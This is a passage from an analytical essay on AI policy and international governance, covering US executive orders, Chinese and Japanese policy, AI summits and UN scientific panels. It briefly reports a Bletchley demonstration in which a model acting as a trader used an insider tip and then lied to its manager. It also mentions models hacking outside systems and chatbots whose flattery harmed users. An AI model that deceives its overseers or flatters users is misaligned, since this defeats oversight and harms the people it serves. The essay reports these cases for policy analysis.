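On 4 May, company heads met mostly with Vice President Kamala Harris and White House aides, and Biden dropped in. On 20 June, in San Francisco, he met a group of independent experts that included Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Buolamwini, who had shown that facial recognition worked worst on darker-skinned women; and Doudna, a Nobel laureate in chemistry.

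In July seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House about testing and security. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies training the very largest models to tell the government about them and share their safety test results.

Bruce Reed, the aide who ran Biden's AI policy, told the Associated Press that the president had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, and that it added to his worries. Bill Clinton's staff told a similar story about a thriller and his concern over biological weapons. In 2022, Biden's officials had published principles for the use of AI, so the White House was interested in the subject before any of these meetings.

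Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, ending its reporting requirement. The US AI Safety Institute survived, by David Lewis's definition of closure. The Commerce Department had set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an old agency with permanent staff. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on security risks and on helping American industry, but it kept its place in the government and its role in testing models.

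Trump returned to the subject because of a new model, Anthropic's Mythos, which in the spring of 2026 proved able to find security flaws in much of the world's software. Fortune (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms.

An early draft of an AI executive order would have required companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 90 days before release. Trump shelved it in May. Senior aides then persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, and he approved a new version on the evening of 1 June, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. This account relies on two unnamed officials, and nobody has published minutes.

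Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the next day. Under the order, companies can choose to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency, NIST and other agencies had 60 days to act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

Trump's order is more ambitious than Biden's in one respect, because it seeks access to the models themselves, while Biden's required only information about them. But it has much less legal force. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that it does not compel companies to share anything.

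Officials finished the testing framework in August but kept it secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the next month. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system because a company may feel unable to release a model the government has objected to, even though no law stops it. Conner also asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models without any decision in London.

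### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, after a series of safety failures at AI companies, Trump had lunch with their leaders at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Amodei said it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility.

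Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. None of the four holds a scientific post. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026) and has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It also has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026).

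The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the task force's leaders will build a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and similar incidents early. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

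They did ask the president's science advisers to study the dangers of AI, including cyberattacks, biological and other dual-use risks, and the difficulty of keeping models under control. This is the closest Trump's AI policy has come to a formal scientific review. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named thirteen members in March, with Sacks as a co-chair. However, Scientific American reported that all except one are leading technology executives, and the council has only one university researcher.

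Three members, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, have ties to companies that signed the accord. Eisenhower's science committee had the job of checking claims by agencies that wanted money for their projects, whereas the present council will assess risks from products that some of its members sell.

On 3 December the task force's leaders and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. The companies have until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadline makes this promise easier to check, but missing it carries no legal penalty.

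The task force is therefore in the weakest position of any body in the American record. It has no statute or permanent staff, and it sits close to the president, like the White House pandemic offices that successive presidents closed. A task force can still be useful if it hands its work to a stronger body before it ends. NIST and its testing centre are the obvious candidates, since they have survived one change of president.

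### China: lectures to the Politburo

The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of China's Communist Party, holds regular study sessions at which an invited expert lectures and the party leader then speaks. Two have dealt with AI. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning, of Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured in April 2025. Both belong to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and neither came from a large technology company. Gao did have an interest in public funding for AI, because he also ran a state laboratory in Shenzhen.

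State media name the lecturer but devote most of each report to Xi's remarks, so outsiders don't know how much Gao or Zheng said about AI's dangers. In 2018 Xi described AI as a strategic technology and said it must be safe, reliable and controllable. In 2025 he said it brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor it, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

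The dates suggest that the lectures mostly confirmed existing policy. In July 2017, fifteen months before Gao spoke, China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In July 2024, nine months before Zheng's lecture, a party meeting called for a system to oversee AI safety. The leadership chooses both the topic and the speaker, so the selection problem is severe.

A session can still matter to officials below the top leadership, because a published speech by Xi shows every ministry and province what to work on. After the 2018 session, a government expert committee issued principles for AI governance in June 2019. Binding rules followed for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and for deepfakes and chatbots in 2023. The internet regulator wrote these rules under existing laws on cybersecurity and data, much as British ministers had used the Health and Safety at Work Act to control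 genetic research. The regulator was responding to particular products, and the chatbot rules came within months of ChatGPT's release, so the 2018 lecture explains little of the rules' content.

After the 2025 session, China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI covering ethics, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. China thus has firmer national legal rules on AI than Britain or the United States. Xi has been in power throughout, so it is unknown whether the rules would outlast him.

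### Japan: from a visit by Altman to a statute

Japan is the best comparison because it had the same mixture of meetings as Britain but passed a law. Altman visited Kishida on 10 April 2023 and told reporters afterwards that OpenAI was considering opening an office in Japan, which it did a year later. Kishida was about to host the G7 summit in Hiroshima, and members of his party were already working on an AI policy paper, so he had reasons to take up the subject regardless of the visit.

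On 11 May the government's new AI Strategy Council met for the first time. Its chairman was Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor and Japan's best-known deep learning researcher. He was also an outside director of SoftBank Group, a large technology investor, and the council included people from Sony and the AI company Preferred Networks. It is therefore harder to separate independent scientists from companies in Japan than in the other cases. The council did give Kishida continuing advice from people with a range of employers, which one visit from Altman could not.

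Japan opened its own AI safety institute in February 2024, inside an existing information technology agency. In May 2025 its parliament passed an act to promote AI development and use. The act set up a headquarters of the whole cabinet, chaired by the prime minister, and required a national plan, which ministers adopted that December. By then both Kishida and his successor, Shigeru Ishiba, had left office. All three prime ministers in this period came from the same party, so the law has not faced a change of governing party, which the British institute has survived.

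The act also gave industry little reason to resist it. Companies must cooperate with the government, and officials can investigate serious problems and offer guidance, but there are no fines. A law like this may last for decades without preventing much harm, so its effect will be a more important test for Japan than its survival.

### Should company heads be the ones to brief?

Critics of these meetings argue that company heads use them to shape the rules for their own industry. Executives can describe distant dangers that make their products sound powerful, then propose remedies that suit them, such as voluntary promises or licences that smaller rivals would struggle to obtain. Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, eight days before he met Sunak. The next month TIME reported, citing documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials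 to weaken parts of the EU's AI law. A leader who had heard only OpenAI's public position would have misunderstood what the company wanted.

The usual defense of briefings by AI companies is that nobody else has the evidence. A report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2025), found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a few companies and that the government was "playing catch-up". Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly note that national security agencies depend on models that private firms built and the government cannot replicate. On this view, a president who refused to meet the companies would know less about the risk, and university scientists who gave the briefings instead would rely on what the companies chose to publish.

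The reply is right about access, but it assumes that companies pass on what they know. Basu notes that on the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Kinnard (2026) reports in *'We can't stifle it'* that Brockman, OpenAI's president, was at the lunch. The people with the most relevant evidence may be engineers several levels below the person who meets the US president, as was the case at Edward Teller's laboratory in the 1980s.

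Company heads sometimes argue for policies that seem to go against their own interests. Amodei has been the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing the most advanced AI development, which would also delay his own company's products. Critics answer that slowing everyone might favour the firms already ahead. The record cannot settle his motives, but the truth of a claim about a model's abilities does not depend on them.

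The change from 90 days to 30 is more informative because it concerned a specific burden on the companies. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the result as a win for industry, and both Anthropic and OpenAI praised the order. The public accounts do not establish that company lobbying caused the change, since officials who wanted light regulation for its own sake would have made it too.

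The better way to resolve the dispute is for companies to supply evidence and someone else to check it. The British institute and its American counterpart already do this when they test a model before release, and in 2024 they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But a company can refuse testing or allow too little time for it. A legal right to test would greatly weaken the argument that only companies have the necessary knowledge, but neither Sunak's meeting nor Trump's order created one.

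Governments could also hear more from the companies that buy AI, as the Montreal Protocol's technical committees did from firms that bought CFCs. Banks, hospitals and software firms would bear much of the damage from a dangerous model, and they have their own evidence of failures. Bessent and Powell called in bank chiefs in the spring of 2026 to warn them, and could also have asked them to report what they were seeing.

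## AI summits and scientific panels, 2023 to 2027

The bodies that national leaders set up after AI briefings cannot bind companies or governments abroad, so since 2023 governments have also tried to reach agreements on AI at summits and at the United Nations. They have held four summits, and the fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027.

| Summit | Main text | Signatories | US | Britain | China |
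|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | About 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

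None of these texts is a treaty. The New Delhi Declaration has the most signatories and commits them to very little, which fits Barrett's point that governments readily accept agreements that require nothing of them.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Rishi Sunak's foreign secretary promoted the first summit in a speech to the UN Security Council in July 2023. Shortly before the summit, British officials released a paper on the abilities and risks of the most advanced models. At Bletchley, researchers from Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, demonstrated one of the dangers with a model acting as a stock trader at an invented firm. The model used an illegal insider tip and then lied about it to its manager.

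Most countries sent ministers, so few heads of government saw the demonstrations. Sunak, who had called the summit months earlier, was using scientists to persuade other governments, as Thatcher had at her ozone conference.

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate and meet again. On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed with the leading companies that governments would test new models before release, though the companies took part voluntarily. The summit's main lasting results are the British and American testing institutes and the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that the participants agreed to support.

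The leaders met by video at the Seoul summit, a few days after an interim version of the scientists' report came out. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Within a year of the summit, Sunak, Joe Biden and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had all left office. The network continued, and in December 2025 its members renamed it to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

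### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

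METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies in 2025. Several appeared in the week before the deadline, and the count did not rise during the rest of the year.

Companies were more willing to publish frameworks than to be bound by them. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a safety report, which it published some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its promise. In April OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind. It now promises to delay only if it believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The commitments include no penalties for delaying a report or loosening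 a framework.

The idea became more durable when legislators wrote it into law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and report serious safety incidents. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, the law's reporting rules drew on a state-commissioned expert report and on the International AI Safety Report. The Seoul commitments probably helped too, because most of the affected companies already had a framework, so the new duty added little to their work. The law also covers companies that never signed at Seoul, and a later governor cannot revoke it alone.

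### Paris and New Delhi

Emmanuel Macron named the third meeting the AI Action Summit and widened it to cover investment, jobs and energy. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out twelve days before the summit, but the summit statement barely reflects it. JD Vance, the US vice president, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the refusal as part of a sharp turn in British policy towards American priorities. British officials said the text was too vague about global governance and national security, and both explanations may be true. The summit's main lasting product is Current AI, a foundation that started with $400 million to fund public-interest AI projects.

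India focused the fourth summit on access to AI and economic development. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the meeting, and the United States declined to endorse it. At the summit Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still signed the New Delhi Declaration, whose measures are voluntary. Several companies promised to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

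Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit, in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Each host has chosen its own subject and drafted its own text, and the series has no permanent secretariat to check whether governments kept the promises they made at the previous summit. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, set a fixed schedule for its members to review their controls.

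### How scientists write the International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the report after the Bletchley summit and asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The government funds the work, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat. About thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominate a representative to an advisory panel.

The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, summarises published research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how well technical safeguards work. About a hundred experts contributed to each full edition. The advisory panel and outside reviewers from universities, companies and campaign groups comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to change. The report does not recommend policies. In the autumn of 2025 the team also published two short updates, because a yearly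 report was already falling behind developments in AI.

Governments do not approve the report's text, which is the biggest difference from the IPCC. The United States could therefore withhold its support in 2026 without delaying publication or weakening the content. But governments can easily ignore findings they never approved, and the report also depends on one country's budget.

The report seems to have influenced officials more than the summits did. At a forum that Tanner and colleagues describe, participants said that its categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) had appeared in Chinese AI law and were shaping how Chinese officials track problems. The participants spoke anonymously, and Chinese drafters could have found similar categories elsewhere, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

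### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all 193 member states. Secretary-General António Guterres called the dialogue annual, according to a UN transcript, but the Assembly has so far provided only for sessions in 2026 and 2027. The panel has a three-year mandate.

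The Assembly approved the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, became co-chairs. The panel first met on 3 March and published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July. The report's central warning, according to the page introducing it, is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities. The panel also describes a problem familiar from the ozone talks, that policymakers need evidence but may have to act before it is clear. It documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. In September the panel published a brief on the loss of human control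 over AI.

Governments discussed the report at the first dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. Governments' top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. This difference matters for any future agreement because poorer countries may expect something in return for accepting safety rules, as they did in the ozone negotiations. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and growth.

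The second session of the Global Dialogue on AI will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair it. They have a harder task than the first co-chairs, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. They must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities in time for a UN review of digital policy that September. The first co-chairs reported that governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and form of AI governance.

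### Is the panel independent?

The panel's designers tried to protect it from governments, companies and the UN itself. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any such influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep big technology companies from influencing the panel, but four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones.

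Oweke also points out that the founding resolution did not explain how the panel would settle its working methods. In the IPCC and a similar body on biodiversity, an assembly of governments sets the rules for conflicts of interest and approving reports. A week after the AI panel's first report, Virginia Dignum, who had served on an earlier UN advisory body on AI, and colleagues including Jason Tucker argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

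The resolution partly addresses these concerns by requiring members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts of interest, and by allowing no more than two to share a nationality or an employer. Barring company researchers would also deprive the panel of people who know how the newest models work. These points address the concern about individual members better than the concern about procedure. Readers can learn from disclosures who has a conflict, but they would need published rules to check whether that person helped write the relevant chapter. Such rules would be fairly easy to publish before the next report, which is due for the May dialogue.

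### Company heads at Évian and the Security Council

On 17 June 2026, two weeks before the panel reported, G7 leaders had a working lunch with technology executives at their summit in Évian, France. Macron's government had invited executives from the main American AI companies and the French developer Mistral AI, a step Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented for a G7 summit. The conversation covered regulation, networks and infrastructure. The guests came mainly from companies, so this was not a scientific briefing in the strict sense.

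The most detailed text on AI from the Évian summit was about children. Leaders called for chatbots to adapt to a user's age and for joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They did not mention the Hiroshima process, a 2023 scheme under which developers report on their safety practices, although officials had updated it a month earlier. Leaders also promised to work towards common standards for assessing models, which is the commitment most relevant to severe risks, but no standard exists yet.

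The UN Security Council had discussed AI before, including at meeting 10005, which South Korea's president led in September 2025. France convened another session on 23 September 2026. Speakers included Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Bengio told the members that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

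Amodei made the most specific requests. He asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify which models have dangerous abilities, and to set common standards for testing (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". The day before, Trump had said the United States would reject efforts to control the technology as it tried to beat China.

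The United States can veto any Council resolution, so Kratsios's answer ruled one out for now. Several listeners were foreign ministers, who would still have to persuade their own leaders. The session let Bengio present the evidence to the Council in public, with an American official in the room, but the American position remained the same as it had been in New Delhi seven months earlier.

### Britain's G20 year

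On 22 September, Andy Burnham had offered Britain as an alternative host for the debate, telling the General Assembly that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) quotes Burnham promising to work towards common global principles and standards. He called Britain an honest broker with ties to America, Europe, China and India, according to *Burnham*, a report by the Norwegian news agency NTB. On 21 September, Norway and Finland had launched an appeal for international control of AI, which more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had joined.

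On 30 November Burnham gave more detail on his proposed Manchester Compact, which would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for companies to report incidents and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements inside the British government and very little time as the obstacles.

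Britain will seek an international agreement on AI regulation before it passes an AI law of its own, although members of Parliament want stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). With ozone, American domestic rules, and the threat of more, came before the treaty. A British AI law would have less force than those rules did, because few of the largest developers are British and some might delay releasing models there. But it would at least show other governments that the rules work, and it would remain in place if the G20 talks failed.

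### Geneva, June 2027

The Swiss government has given the fifth summit the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office, BAKOM. The physicist Fabiola Gianotti is in charge of preparations. She ran the CERN particle physics laboratory from 2016 to 2025, which is useful experience because many governments fund CERN jointly.

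The Geneva summit's ambitions look modest. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or results. The Council wants partnerships and initiatives that last beyond the summit, but the document names none. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the work, has said that global governance of AI is good if it is "minimal" (Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026)). The summit falls seven weeks after the New York dialogue and during Britain's G20 year, so Gianotti could use it to settle the details of something governments are already negotiating elsewhere, and without that it will probably produce a fifth declaration.

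### China's route

China has taken part in the summits and the UN dialogue while building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a summit of Pacific countries, where Trump skipped the leaders' meeting. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way to help other countries build their own AI.

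Participants in the Brookings forum noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and thought the organisation offered few clear commitments. That may be too dismissive, because a body with a treaty, a headquarters and a steady budget would have a stronger legal form than anything the summit series has created. But nothing in the organisation's stated purpose would stop a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model.

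The talks between Trump and Xi deal more directly with AI risks. The two leaders met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September, and agreed to improve communication about those risks (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). This was partly a restart, since the Biden administration had held talks with Chinese officials on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. As the Washington summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The next day both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the same two results in *Urgent* (2026).

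After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the new promise in a television interview, and it lacks the detail either side would need to accuse the other of breaking it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

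### AI against the conditions for a lasting treaty

The main difference between ozone and climate policy was how much the most important countries stood to lose or gain from stricter rules. In this respect, AI looks more like climate change, though it shares some of ozone's advantages.

According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Two governments could therefore regulate most of the machines that train the largest models. CFC production was similarly concentrated, with a few chemical companies making most of the supply. Unlike CFCs, though, a model can be copied for free once its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work. Thousands of people can then run and modify it on far smaller machines.

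DuPont could sell a replacement for its CFCs, but no company has a harmless replacement for a very capable general model, because the ability to find security flaws helps both defenders and attackers. Replacements may exist for particular uses. A hospital, for example, does not need a model that can design a virus, and developers can leave some dangerous material out of training.

Satellites can spot a large data centre, but outsiders cannot see what its chips are computing. Researchers have proposed chips that record their own work for inspectors, but governments have not adopted them. The 1963 test ban covered the kinds of tests each side could detect, which suggests starting verification with what inspectors can already check, such as whether a company tested a model before release.

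The United States has trade leverage because American companies design the best AI chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, it further restricted China's access to these chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Montreal Protocol offered trade to any country that accepted its controls, but the United States uses its leverage to stay ahead. China cannot get better chips by adopting safety rules, so the restrictions mainly give it a reason to make its own. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the chips it could still buy and that Chinese chips were probably many years behind.

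**National costs and benefits.** Trump's government expects to gain from winning the AI race and to lose from slowing down, which is close to the American view of the Kyoto Protocol. However, the damage from a serious AI accident might come soon and might well start in the United States, where most of the largest systems run. The American government has published no cost-benefit estimates for AI like those Reagan's officials had for ozone. The study that Trump's Super Intelligence Force has requested could supply part of such an estimate, and an American estimate would probably carry more weight in Washington than another international report.

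CFCs had almost no military value, but armies want AI for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons, so governments will suspect each other of cheating. Rivals can still make limited agreements, as they did on nuclear weapons, usually after a scare such as the Cuban missile crisis. At the Security Council, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the present to the dawn of the atomic age. The comparison is less hopeful than he may have intended, because the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946.

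The UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four to seven months. Members of the Montreal Protocol must review their controls at least every four years. If the trend held for four years, agents that can now complete a one-hour task would be able to complete tasks of about 116 hours at the slower rate and 4,096 hours at the faster one. The trend may not last that long, but an AI treaty would need a much faster way to change its rules than a review every four years.

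### An IPCC or a Montreal panel for AI?

Sunak cited the IPCC as a model before the Bletchley summit. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman (then head of Inflection AI), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and several others proposed a similar body, an International Panel on AI Safety. They argued that governments needed an agreed account of the facts before they could negotiate.

Critics of the analogy argue first that the IPCC is slow. It takes six or seven years to finish a round of reports, which Oweke contrasts with the UN panel's yearly schedule, and the IPCC's members are deadlocked over when to publish the next set. Climate scientists work largely from public data, while much of the best evidence on AI belongs to the companies being assessed. Good IPCC reports also did not persuade the US Senate to support the Kyoto Protocol.

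The two existing panels avoid the IPCC's slowness by keeping governments out of the drafting, but they get less commitment from governments as a result. That is probably the right choice for a technology that changes this quickly. Having both panels gives some protection if the British government stops funding one or the General Assembly lets the other lapse. However, their similar conclusions confirm each other less than they seem to, because Bengio leads one panel and co-leads the other.

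A counterpart to the Montreal Protocol's technology panels would have engineers from companies that make or buy AI answer narrow questions about what is feasible and by when. Neither AI panel is set up for this. But companies joined the Montreal committees because controls were coming and they wanted to know how to cope. Without a binding rule, AI companies have little reason to share what they know, and those that do take part could use the committee to argue for weak standards.

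A technical committee therefore needs a rule to support, and the most promising is incident reporting. The Manchester Compact would call for it, California's law requires it, G7 leaders discussed it at Évian, and the United States and China have promised a channel for it. Participants at the Brookings forum worried that governments would define incidents differently, making their reports impossible to compare. California and New York are already working on a shared definition, and the OECD has a classification that others could adopt. Reporting does not require the United States to slow down or China to open its data centres, so governments could probably agree on it sooner than on limits. A shared record of failures would also give both panels evidence they cannot get now.
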